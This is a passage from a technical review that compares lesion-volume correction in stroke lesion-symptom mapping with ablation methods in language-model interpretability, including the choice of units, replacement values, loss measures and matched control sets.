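Another approach is to map separate abilities instead of broad scores. If broad scores follow volume because they mix several abilities, a correction might then be less important. Butler, Lambon Ralph and Woollams (2014), in *Capturing multidimensionality in stroke aphasia*, tried to separate these abilities in 31 people at least a year after a left-hemisphere stroke. They gave each person a large set of tests and entered 17 of the scores into a principal component analysis to find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences between patients. They then rotated the dimensions so that each test belonged as far as possible to one of them.

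The analysis produced three uncorrelated factors that together explained 82% of the variance. Tests of repetition and digit span contributed most to the first, which Butler and colleagues called phonology (the handling of speech sounds). Matching words to pictures and judging synonyms contributed to the second, semantics. The third, executive cognition, was based mainly on reasoning puzzles. Picture naming contributed to both phonology and semantics.

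Before rotation, the analysis gave a single factor reflecting overall severity, which correlated with lesion volume at −0.545. After rotation, the correlations with volume were −0.325 for phonology, −0.260 for semantics and −0.411 for executive cognition, and only the last was statistically significant. Individual tests still correlated with volume, with synonym judgement at −0.602. Phonology mapped onto the upper and middle temporal lobe and part of the arcuate fasciculus, and semantics mapped onto the front of the temporal lobe. Executive cognition did not map significantly onto any region. Adding lesion volume to the model did not change this pattern.

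That last check is the most useful part of the result, because it shows that the maps did not depend on a debatable correction. The lower correlations are less impressive than they look, because rotation spread the relationship with volume over three scores without reducing it. The three factors are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with volume can be added, and they total 34%, compared with 30% for the severity score alone. With only 31 patients, a correlation of −0.325 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to −0.6.

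Splitting the scores has a clear advantage over regression because it keeps differences between patients even when lesion volume predicts them. Mapping speech sounds and word meaning separately also gives a more interpretable answer than mapping "severity", with or without a correction for volume.

### Why volume is no ordinary covariate

Adjusting for age makes sense because age is separate from the lesion. Lesion volume, however, is the sum of the damaged voxels, so it includes the voxel under test. Enlarging a lesion also means damaging tissue at a particular location, and that damage may be what lowers the score. In *The strange role of brain lesion size in cognitive neuropsychology*, Sperber questions whether lesion size affects cognition in a way that can be understood separately from location. On this view, volume control does not meet the usual requirements for adjusting for a covariate.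 It may still improve a map in some situations, but a researcher can't justify it just by calling volume a confounder.

Controlling for volume can produce a false result, as the hundred patients show. Suppose, as in the original version, that only damage to A matters, and that B is tested with volume as a covariate. The regression compares patients whose lesions are the same size. Nobody with a 10 ml lesion has damage to B, and everybody with a 70 ml lesion does, so all the evidence comes from the 20 patients with 40 ml lesions. Ten of them have damage to B and lost no points. The other ten have damage to A instead and lost 20 points each. Damage to B therefore appears to prevent a 20-point loss.

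The algebra gives the same answer. Write A and B for the state of each area, 1 if damaged and 0 if not. Then:

1. V = 10 + 30A + 30B, by the definition of volume.
2. A = (V − 10)/30 − B, rearranging the first line.
3. Points lost = 20A = 20(V − 10)/30 − 20B, since only A matters.

The coefficient of B is −20 because volume is a collider here, and holding it fixed creates a negative relationship between damage to A and damage to B. When A is tested, the regression correctly gives it a coefficient of 20 and volume a coefficient of 0, because damage to A completely explains the scores.

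The table below shows the results of the corrections for the same hundred patients. Direct total lesion volume control puts b in different units, so for that method the table shows the loss b implies for an average patient with damage to the area.

| Correction | Loss attributed to A | Loss attributed to B |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 20 | 0 |
| None | 20 | 12 |
| Volume as a covariate | 20 | −20 |
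| Volume regressed out of the score | 4 | −4 |
| Volume regressed out of the lesion map | 20 | −20 |
| Volume regressed out of both | 20 | −20 |
| Direct total lesion volume control | 19.4 | 9.8 |

None of them gives the correct result for B. Regressing volume out of the score nearly eliminates the true effect of A as well. Direct control does the least damage but also corrects the least, lowering t for B only from 7.4 to about 5.7, so B would stay on the map.

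This example is extreme because A and B account for all the differences in lesion volume. Real lesions also include varying amounts of other tissue. Suppose this tissue doesn't affect the score and its volume is unrelated to damage in A or B. If the standard deviation of its volume is 10 ml, the covariate method estimates that damage to B raises the score by 6.9 points. At about 15.5 ml, the two errors cancel and the method correctly estimates that damage to B has no effect. At 30 ml, it estimates that damage to B lowers the score by 7.6 points, and this figure approaches the uncorrected 12 as the standard deviation increases further. The estimated loss from damage to A is 20 points throughout. The same adjustment can therefore overcorrect, undercorrect or be exactly right, depending on how much the volume of irrelevant tissue varies, and a researcher with real patients doesn't know which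 case applies.

Adjusting for A itself avoids all this. Volume is a poor stand-in for A because it contains B too.

### What correction does to real and simulated maps

Sperber and colleagues looked for these effects in 183 stroke patients. Their data came from a study that excluded people with aphasia, because language problems would have affected the other tests. They mapped impairments in copying drawings, finding bells among other shapes on a sheet of paper, and repeating strings of digits. Patients with larger lesions tended to do worse on all three tests, with correlations between lesion volume and impairment of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.18.

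For copying, adjusting for age, sex or high blood pressure changed the map only moderately. Overlap with the unadjusted map, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), stayed between 0.63 and 0.76. Adjusting for volume reduced it to 0.003, so the corrected map marked almost entirely different places. For the bells test, volume control left almost nothing except a tiny cluster in the white matter. On both tests, it also produced regions where damage was associated with significantly *better* performance. Some damage may really help, but the arithmetic of A and B is a simpler explanation, since among patients with lesions of the same size, those with damage in a harmless place have less damage elsewhere.

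To test which map was more accurate, Sperber and colleagues also simulated deficits. They placed a sphere with a radius of 1 cm at random in the area covered by the lesions, and gave lower scores on average to patients whose lesions touched it. Lesion volume had no effect of its own on the scores. They repeated this with 30 spheres. The maps had a median of 584 significant voxels without correction and 11 with volume as a covariate. The correction made the maps much smaller but did not change the share of significant voxels that lay inside the sphere. Each sphere held about 520 voxels, so even if all 11 had been inside it, they would have covered only 2% of it.

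The correction weakened the statistics most where damage was most closely tied to large lesions, with a correlation of −0.65 between the two across the brain. A volume-corrected map therefore partly shows where large strokes tend not to fall. In a further simulation, Sperber and colleagues shuffled the patients' scores so that they were unrelated to the lesions, and used a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none. Adding any covariate increased the number of voxels with evidence for a nonexistent effect, and volume had the largest influence.

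Sperber and colleagues studied patients with fairly mild strokes and tested volume only as a covariate. DeMarco and Turkeltaub studied people with long-standing damage, and the brain-wide bias they describe may be a bigger problem where lesions are larger. Sperber and colleagues did not try direct total lesion volume control, which did better in the much larger simulation by Moore and colleagues.

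| Result | No correction | Regression on volume | Direct total lesion volume control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a significant result | 70.2% | 68.0% | 57.5% |
| Significant maps that touched the target | 68.0% | 70.8% | 81.2% |
| Share of the target found | 42.1% | 43.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of flagged voxels outside the target | 96.8% | 95.9% | 94.4% |

Moore and colleagues conclude that direct control is the best of the three. Its maps were more likely to overlap the target, and a slightly smaller share of the voxels they flagged lay outside it. But the last two rows cover only analyses that found something, and direct control found nothing in more than four out of ten. If an empty map counts as finding 0% of the target, the average share found is 28% with direct control and 30% with either of the others. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the uncorrected results include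 a cruder test that Moore and colleagues never combined with a correction. Direct control seems to produce somewhat more reliable maps but also more empty ones. Well over 90% of flagged voxels lay outside the target in every column, so no correction came close to eliminating false positives.

### When to correct

Whether to control for lesion volume should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who wants to describe which lesions go with a deficit, or to predict how a patient will do, has no reason to remove volume. Volume provides some of the information needed for these aims, and may provide most of it for overall severity. Moore and colleagues also consider a correction unnecessary when the aim is to miss as little as possible.

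A study needs to correct for lesion volume if it claims that damage in one region matters more than a similar amount of damage elsewhere, because an uncorrected map can't distinguish that region from any other that large lesions tend to include. Moore and colleagues recommend direct total lesion volume control. Regressing volume out of both the score and the lesion map is stricter, but it can create false protective effects, as the example shows. Regressing it out of the score alone is hard to defend. If a particular other region might explain the deficit, such as a neighbouring area supplied by the same artery, adjusting for damage to that region is better than adjusting for volume, provided that enough patients have damage to only one of the two.

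Either way, the researcher should publish the maps with and without the correction, as Sperber and colleagues advise. Lesion volume is more closely tied to damage in some regions than in others, so the correction penalizes some regions and favours others, and a reader who sees only the corrected map can't tell which regions are which. *The cognitive and neural underpinnings of discourse coherence in post-stroke aphasia* reports both maps for the ability to tell a coherent story, to reduce the risk of missing real effects.

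A region that appears on both maps is the most likely to matter, though it may appear only because it shares an artery with the region that does. A region that disappears after correction may have been a by-product of large lesions, or it may be one of several regions the ability depends on, and the two maps alone can't show which. A region that appears only after correction is the most suspect, especially if damage there seems to improve the ability.

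## Carrying out an ablation: what to remove and how to measure the loss

Unlike a neurologist, a researcher who ablates part of a network chooses the damage. The researcher must decide which unit to remove, what value to put in its place, and how to measure what the network has lost. Each decision can change which components look important.

### The unit

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons. A large unit probably does several things, so removing it impairs many tasks. A single neuron may do so little that removing it has no visible effect.

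Li and Subramani found a trade-off between specificity and consistency. Removing heads and blocks impaired other tasks almost as much as the intended one, while neurons were much more specific. But heads and blocks were more consistent across examples of the same task. For each example, they selected the top-scoring tenth of the units, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the examples. This shared set typically covered 88.6% of the units selected for an example with heads and blocks, but only 3.9% with neurons. The shared neurons are therefore more specific to the task than the shared heads, but they miss most of what any one example uses.

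The overlap between tasks came mainly from feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Removing just the components unique to one task hurt that task more than the others only for addition, where accuracy fell by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks. For each of the remaining five tasks, the removal reduced accuracy on the other tasks at least as much.

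A third option is to remove learned features. To find them, researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma-2-2B and found that the features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that neurons are as sparse a basis as these features, so the second network may add work and errors for little gain.

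A learned pattern is also a direction in the space of activations, and the effect of a direction can depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steered a model towards four tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt trained it for this purpose, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary features behave this way. But it means that removing a direction completely may not simply undo what a small amount of it does.

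Researchers can also damage weights instead of outputs. Roll and colleagues replaced a weight matrix W with

W̃ = W ⊙ M,

where M is a matrix of the same size whose entries are 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. With s = 0.25, about a quarter of the weights become zero. This allows partial damage, as in a stroke that destroys part of a region, but the deleted weights do not form a working part of the network.

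### Whether a neuron has one job

The result of removing a neuron is easiest to interpret if the neuron does only one thing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Most researchers had long assumed that neurons mixed unrelated jobs, and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

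A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with one function when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. Setting its output to zero removes both functions. Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored, and on what counts as one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can still serve unrelated topics at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who removed it and tested only questions about the Bible could easily mistake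 it for a Bible neuron.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, even though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Removing one neuron can therefore have almost no effect on the answer, even if what the neuron represents is easy to describe.

It is less clear how many neurons matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They concluded that most neurons have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some really do have several.

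inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post does not test the 90% estimate.

Oskin (2026) reports a much smaller count in *Through the Looking Glass*, after training a network with the design of GPT-2 small. Oskin calculated how much each neuron and each attention-head channel raised or lowered the score of the predicted token. After supporting and opposing contributions cancelled out, 53 components accounted for 90% of a prediction. Removing 13 components changed the prediction, but removing 13 at random did not. These figures count the components that decide one word, whereas the thousands in Gemma 3 are those the model needs to keep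 its whole distribution over next words nearly intact.

### The value to put in its place

Zero is one of many possible outputs of a network component, and often an unusual one, so setting an output to zero may not be equivalent to a lesion, where dead tissue sends no signals. Researchers use four main replacements for a component's output a(x) on a prompt x.

| Replacement | New value | Question it answers |
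|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | ā, the average of a over a reference set of prompts | Does it matter that the output varies between prompts? |
| Resampling | a(x′), the output on another prompt x′ | What happens if the output belongs to the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant that gives the lowest average loss | How well can the network do with no information about the prompt from this component? |

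*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between mean and zero ablation by writing the output as a(x) = ā + d(x), where ā is constant and d(x) varies with the prompt. Mean ablation removes only d(x), while zero ablation also removes ā. The constant part carries no information about the prompt, but the later layers were trained with it present, so removing it can disrupt them.

Suppose a component outputs 4 on the three quarters of prompts where the right answer is "no", and 6 on the quarter where it is "yes". Suppose also that the later layers set the log-odds of "yes" to 3 × (output − 5). The intact network then gives the right answer a probability of about 95% on every prompt. The table shows the effects of the four replacements. Loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer.

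| Output | Average loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.05 | 100% |
| Zero | 3.75 | 75% |
| Mean (4.5) | 0.58 | 75% |
| Resampled at random | 1.17 | 62.5% |
| Optimal constant (4.63) | 0.56 | 75% |

All four replacements remove the same information, yet the loss under zero ablation is more than six times the loss under mean ablation. An output of 0 makes the network assign a probability close to 1 to "no", even when the answer is "yes". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of harm spoofing, and attributes to it all damage beyond that caused by the optimal constant, a*. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than a*, because a* is by definition the best constant, and the average loss from a randomly drawn value is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

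Each replacement can put the network in a state that never occurred in training. Zero may be far outside the component's usual output range. The mean and the optimal constant may be values the component never produces, as with the mean in the example, where the component outputs only 4 or 6. A resampled value is realistic on its own but may conflict with the rest of the network's activity, which still reflects the original prompt. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their lesions as a stress test of the model and don't infer a component's normal function from them alone.

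Mean ablation and the optimal constant can make a necessary component look irrelevant if it does the same thing on every prompt, because both can preserve its output. The result also depends on the reference set, since a component that responds to French hardly varies across English prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

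### How often the replacement changes the result

Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros changed the results little in several recent comparisons. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means taken from altered versions of the prompts. For heads and blocks, the drops in accuracy correlated at 0.97 with those from zeroing. For neurons, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80 with their two selection methods, and the neurons looked somewhat more specific under mean ablation.

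*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with mean values, a difference well within the variation between samples of the data. Removing five random heads lowered the score by about 6%.

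Agreement of this kind is less reassuring if the components' average output is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the two replacements in several families of models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were nearly zero, so the two replacements were almost identical. It was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations often differed clearly from zero. Calculating the means before an ablation takes little compute and shows whether the choice of replacement is likely to matter.

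*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also found that the choice of replacement value affected results in GPT-2 small. On a task of working out which of two people receives an object, ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. For random replacements, the experiment used the same draw for a given head in every condition compared, so that a difference between draws could not be mistaken for an effect of the ablation.

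The choice of replacement value matters far more when researchers keep a few components and replace the rest. Oskin tested both directions on the same components. Removing them changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. When Oskin kept only these components, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Much of what the network adds at a given position lowers the score of the predicted token. Zeroing everything else also removes these negative contributions, which makes the remaining components look more capable than they are.

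Rankings may not carry over between replacements either. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods found important components well when the replacement came from another prompt, but much less well under zero ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends swapping in values from other prompts in most situations, and trying several kinds of prompt because each gives different information. For example, if two prompts differ only in a name, the swap tests whether the component carries information about the name. Zeroing the component can't separate that from everything else it does.

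### The measure

In the worked example, accuracy was 75% with zero, mean and optimal ablation, although their losses ranged from 0.56 to 3.75 nats. Accuracy changes only when a different answer becomes the most probable, so it misses changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same. It also can't fall below zero or rise above 100%.

Probability is continuous, but it can also distort the size of an effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then turns the logits into probabilities. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, most effects of replacing activations are roughly additive in the logits. Probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and shrinks the others. Suppose an ablation lowers the logit of the right answer by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the answer started at 50%, its probability falls by 38 percentage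 points. If it started at 99%, the fall is 6 points, and if it started at 1%, less than one point.

Log-probability is much more sensitive at the low end. In the last case it falls by 1.99 nats, nearly the full change in the logit. But from a start of 99% it falls by only 0.06, so it too becomes insensitive when the network is almost certain of the right answer. The difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one stays sensitive at both ends. It ignores every other token, though, so an ablation that made the network produce gibberish might leave it unchanged.

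The choice of measure can also change where an ability seems to be located. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) replaced feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts. The relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when measured by probability but 1.22 by logit difference. Probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If that answer already has a probability of 99%, removing an opposing component can add at most one percentage point.

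### Huang's five heads

Huang started by checking an existing program for removing attention heads, and found that it did not remove heads. In each layer of GPT-2 small, twelve heads each produce 64 numbers for every position in the text. The network joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, so the output of the layer's attention is

h₁W₁ + h₂W₂ + … + h₁₂W₁₂,

where hᵢ is the output of head i and Wᵢ is the part of the matrix that applies to it. To remove the third head, a researcher sets h₃ to zero before the multiplication, which deletes h₃W₃ and nothing else. The program set 64 of the 768 numbers to zero after the multiplication. Each of those numbers already combined contributions from all twelve heads, so the program deleted a little of every head and most of none.

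This mistake is easy to make because the code still runs normally and returns an effect for each "head". Across the 144 heads, the effects from the incorrect code correlated at only 0.057 with those from the corrected code, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Huang also wrote tests to confirm that an ablation changes only the intended head's numbers and that the original output returns when the ablation is switched off.

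The next problem was that accuracy was a poor measure of the loss. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and 0.0% of the additions that Huang used for comparison, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on addition. The average log-probability of the right answer was −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for addition, and it could rise or fall on both tasks. The network was almost always right on copying, but −0.83 corresponds to a probability of only about 44% for the right answer. Switching to log-probability made it possible to rank the heads on copying and to measure the effect of ablation on addition.

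Choosing the five largest of 144 effects tends to overstate them, because some heads will rank high partly by luck. Huang guarded against this by measuring the effects again on the 100 copying examples not used for the selection. The result didn't change, and the order of the heads was almost the same in both halves of the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Huang then compared the effect of removing the five heads with that of removing two kinds of control set. The first kind was 1,000 random sets of five heads. The second was 1,000 sets of heads Huang had not chosen, matched to the original five by layer, with three from the first layer and one each from the second and the last. This second control matters because removing any head from the early layers might do more harm than average.

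| Result | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between wrong and right removal | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Accuracy on copying | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Average loss per chosen head (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Same, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Same, heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Extra loss on copying compared with addition | 0.139 (p = 0.078) | 0.492 (p = 0.001) |

In GPT-2 small, removing heads from the same layers did somewhat more harm than removing random ones, but none of the 2,000 control sets came close to the chosen heads (p = 0.001 for each comparison). The controls ruled out the possibility that removing any head, or any head in those layers, would have done as much harm. However, they did not match the chosen heads on how strongly removing them disturbed the network. All the figures come from removing one head at a time, so they don't show what removing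 the five together would do, especially if other heads can compensate.

The comparison with addition limited the conclusion the most, because without it, calling the chosen heads "copying heads" would have seemed reasonable. Removing a chosen head raised the loss on addition by about 0.273 nats (calculated by subtraction), two thirds of the increase on copying. The gap between the tasks shrank in the larger rerun (p = 0.274), which used 500 examples per task and which Huang had committed in advance to reporting whatever the result.

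Addition is also an awkward comparison task, because the network can't do it. Its answers are already wrong at −7.44 nats, so a further drop may not mean the same as an equal drop on a task it performs well. DistilGPT2 also got every addition wrong, which weakens its otherwise clear result. A second task that the network performs well would be a better test.

Huang used only zero ablation and suggests mean ablation or resampling as a natural next check. This check seems particularly worthwhile for GPT-2, because zero and mean ablation agreed less for it than for any other model in the grammar study. Some of the 0.412 nats may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on, rather than from losing anything the heads do for copying.

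## Comparing ablations of equal size

Huang's control sets matched the chosen heads in number and layer, but removing the chosen heads may still have disturbed the network more than removing the controls did. Large lesions pose the same problem in patients. To rule out an effect of size, a researcher has to compare the target ablation with others of the same size, and there are several ways to measure size.

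### Four measures of size

The number of units or weights removed is the closest counterpart to lesion volume. Like volume, it is a sum over the damaged parts, and calculating it doesn't require running the network. But a head that adds a lot to the residual stream counts the same as one that adds almost nothing.

The norm of the removed activation captures this difference. If a component adds the vector a(x) to the residual stream on prompt x, and the ablation replaces it with r, the norm is the length of the change, ‖a(x) − r‖, averaged over prompts. It depends on the replacement value, so a component with a large but constant output has a large norm under zero ablation and a norm of zero under mean ablation.

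Another measure is how far the ablation shifts the network's predictions on text unrelated to the task. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of the next token t before and after the ablation, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Researchers average D over many positions in the text.

The last measure is the overall drop in performance, such as a fall in average accuracy over several tests or a rise in perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. An ablation that replaces wrong predictions with different wrong ones can cause a large divergence without lowering performance.

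### An example with three heads

Suppose heads P, Q and R are in the same layer. At a typical position in ordinary text, the intact network gives the most likely next word a probability of 80%. Removing a head lowers the log-odds of that word by the norm of the head's output times the later layers' sensitivity to that output.

| Head removed | Norm | Sensitivity | Fall in log-odds | Divergence (nats) |
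|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |
| Q | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.42 |
| R | 20 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0008 |

Each ablation removes one head, but removing Q changes the output about 500 times as much as removing P. Matching on the norm would not help if the control were R, because what R writes has almost no effect on the later layers.

Now suppose a researcher suspects that Q is a copying head. The network also gives the right word a probability of 80% on copying prompts, and removing any head has the same effect there as on other text. Removing Q raises the loss on copying by 0.82 nats, and removing P raises it by 0.02. If the comparison matches only the number of heads removed, Q looks about 40 times as important for copying as P, even though removing Q raises the loss just as much on other text.

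### How far the measures disagree in real networks

Heads like P seem to be common. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) zeroed heads in 14 language models during MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. They selected the heads separately for each prompt, so this doesn't mean that the same 12% are always inactive. They found such heads most reliably by comparing the norm of a head's output with the average for its layer. A random control set will usually include some of these heads, which makes almost any target look important by comparison.

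A large norm is less informative. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports only a weak correlation between the norm of a random change to a feed-forward block's output and the resulting change in loss. Depending on its direction, a change could have up to a thousand times more effect. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the divergence caused by a small change v in the activations:

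D ≈ ½ vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Two changes of the same length can therefore have very different effects, as with Q and R.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), the divergence typically stayed almost flat as the norm of a change grew, then began to rise roughly linearly. Two ablations with the same norm may fall on different sides of the point where the rise begins.

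Researchers can sometimes make an ablation smaller instead of looking for equally large controls. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's own answer influences its next one. Removing a single direction from the activations at every position left at most 14% of this influence in each of 19 models, but it also raised perplexity on ordinary text considerably in some of them. Most of that increase came from ablating the first token, on which many heads concentrate their attention. When the ablation spared this token, it still left at most 14% of the influence, and perplexity rose by no more than 1.3% in 18 of the models and by 10% in the other.

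### Building a matched control

A matched control set consists of other components whose removal shows what damage of that size does in general. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the test, choose the measure of size and decide how closely the controls must match the target.
2. Select the target components on one set of examples and keep other examples for the test.
3. From the remaining components, draw many sets of the same number, type and layers as the target, and keep those that match it on the chosen measure.
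4. On the held-out examples, measure the harm from removing the target and from removing each control set. If b of m control sets do at least as much harm as the target, then p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).
5. Repeat the comparison on unrelated tasks with the same sets.

The measure has to come first because the measures disagree, and a researcher who chooses afterwards can pick the one that favours the target.

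Matching on type matters because the parts of a transformer are so unequal. Li and Subramani selected the components that mattered most for each task, and in Llama-3.2-3B up to 41% of a selected set were feed-forward blocks, although blocks make up only about 4% of all components. A control matched on number alone would consist almost entirely of attention heads. Li and Subramani therefore matched on number and type, and defined the necessity of a set as

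(accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the target set) / accuracy of the intact network.

Necessity is the harm from removing the selected components minus the harm from removing any components of the same kind. The components were selected on 1,000 examples per task, and necessity was measured on 200 others. It was clearly positive for most tasks but low for Boolean logic, even though much the same heads and blocks recurred across the logic examples.

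Different units need different ways of matching:

- **Weights.** *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared 1,000 targeted weights with 1,000 random ones. It sorted the weights of each matrix into ten bins by magnitude, then drew as many random weights from each bin as the target had there.
- **Neurons.** *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) paired each target neuron with another in the same layer whose average absolute activation was within 10% of the target's, or with the nearest available if none was that close. It drew 20 such sets and recorded how well each matched, so that a reader can check.
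- **Learned features.** *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) added features to the control set in random order until the norm of their combined contribution came within a set tolerance of the target's.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives a convincing example of a matched comparison. For each of seven languages, it selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose activations differed between that language and the others, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. For comparison, it took the same number of control neurons from the same layers and shifted their activations by an equal amount, measured in each neuron's own standard deviations. Changing the target neurons raised the loss in their own language by 1.198 nats on average, compared with 0.013 for the controls.

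Shifts that are equal in standard deviations can differ in norm, so shifting the target neurons might still have caused a larger disturbance. But in the other six languages, shifting them raised the loss by only 0.006 nats, compared with 0.013 for the controls, so a larger disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The exception was Chinese, where shifting the 27 target neurons raised the loss by only 0.009 nats, apparently because most neurons that respond to Chinese also respond to Japanese.

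In some comparisons, the same study corrects for size by dividing the damage by the number of units, but its results give a reason not to, because damage per unit favours small sets. In another model, a looser threshold increased the number of selected neurons from 3,885 to 12,444, but the damage from ablating the single-language sets rose only from 1.47 to 1.64 nats.

A control can also reverse a conclusion. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing up to 50 of the heads whose attention best matched known regulatory links between genes did no significant harm, but removing the same number of random heads did. The heads that best matched known links were therefore less important than average. Without the random control, the first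 result might have suggested that the network had backups for them.

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) shows one way to do the last step. It selected the ten heads and blocks whose removal most reduced the creativity of a model's stories, then removed them while the model answered factual questions, with 200 randomly chosen components as controls. It also measured perplexity on unrelated text to detect general damage.

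### Why a few random sets are not enough

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has six standard attention layers and 18 layers of a kind that uses less compute. It compared removing the six attention layers with removing each of five random sets of six layers. Removing the one random set that included the network's first layer raised perplexity to 204,370, while removing the other random sets gave an average perplexity of 350.

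Mean perplexity was about 66 times as high after removing random layers as after removing the attention layers. If only one of the five random sets included the first layer, the mean perplexity for the random sets was about 41,000. This implies a perplexity of about 620 without the attention layers, which is worse than for the typical random set. The study includes a caution about this comparison. Matching the sets on depth would have helped, because the first layer is not one of the attention layers.

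A single random set gives even less information. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a few directions from a model's activations to reduce the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. Removing an equal number of random directions in the same layers reduced misbehaviour by only 0.7%, but the paper acknowledges that it tested only one random set. The random directions also carried a much smaller share of the model's activity than the target directions, so the control doesn't show whether removing other heavily used directions would have had the same effect as removing the target.

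### Sixteen concepts against 320 random sets

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, drew many more random sets. Wilam looked for neurons that respond to elements of the Python programming language, such as the `for` loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. For each neuron, Wilam took the difference between its average activation at a `for` that begins a loop and at a `for` elsewhere, such as in a comment, and divided the difference by the neuron's spread on ordinary code. The 5% of neurons with the largest results, 7,373 out of 147,456, counted as the carriers of that concept.

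To test whether the carriers mattered, Wilam set them to zero and measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar determines the next token. This was possible for 16 concepts. The controls were random sets of 7,373 neurons, and the experiment covered three stages of the model's training.

| Training tokens so far | Median extra loss from removing carriers (nats) | Concepts above the random average | Concepts above all 320 random sets |
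|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The extra loss varied greatly between concepts. Removing the carriers of `try`, which introduces code that may fail, increased the loss by 5.95 nats more than the average for removing each of 200 random sets. For `lambda`, which defines a small function, the difference was 4.99 nats.

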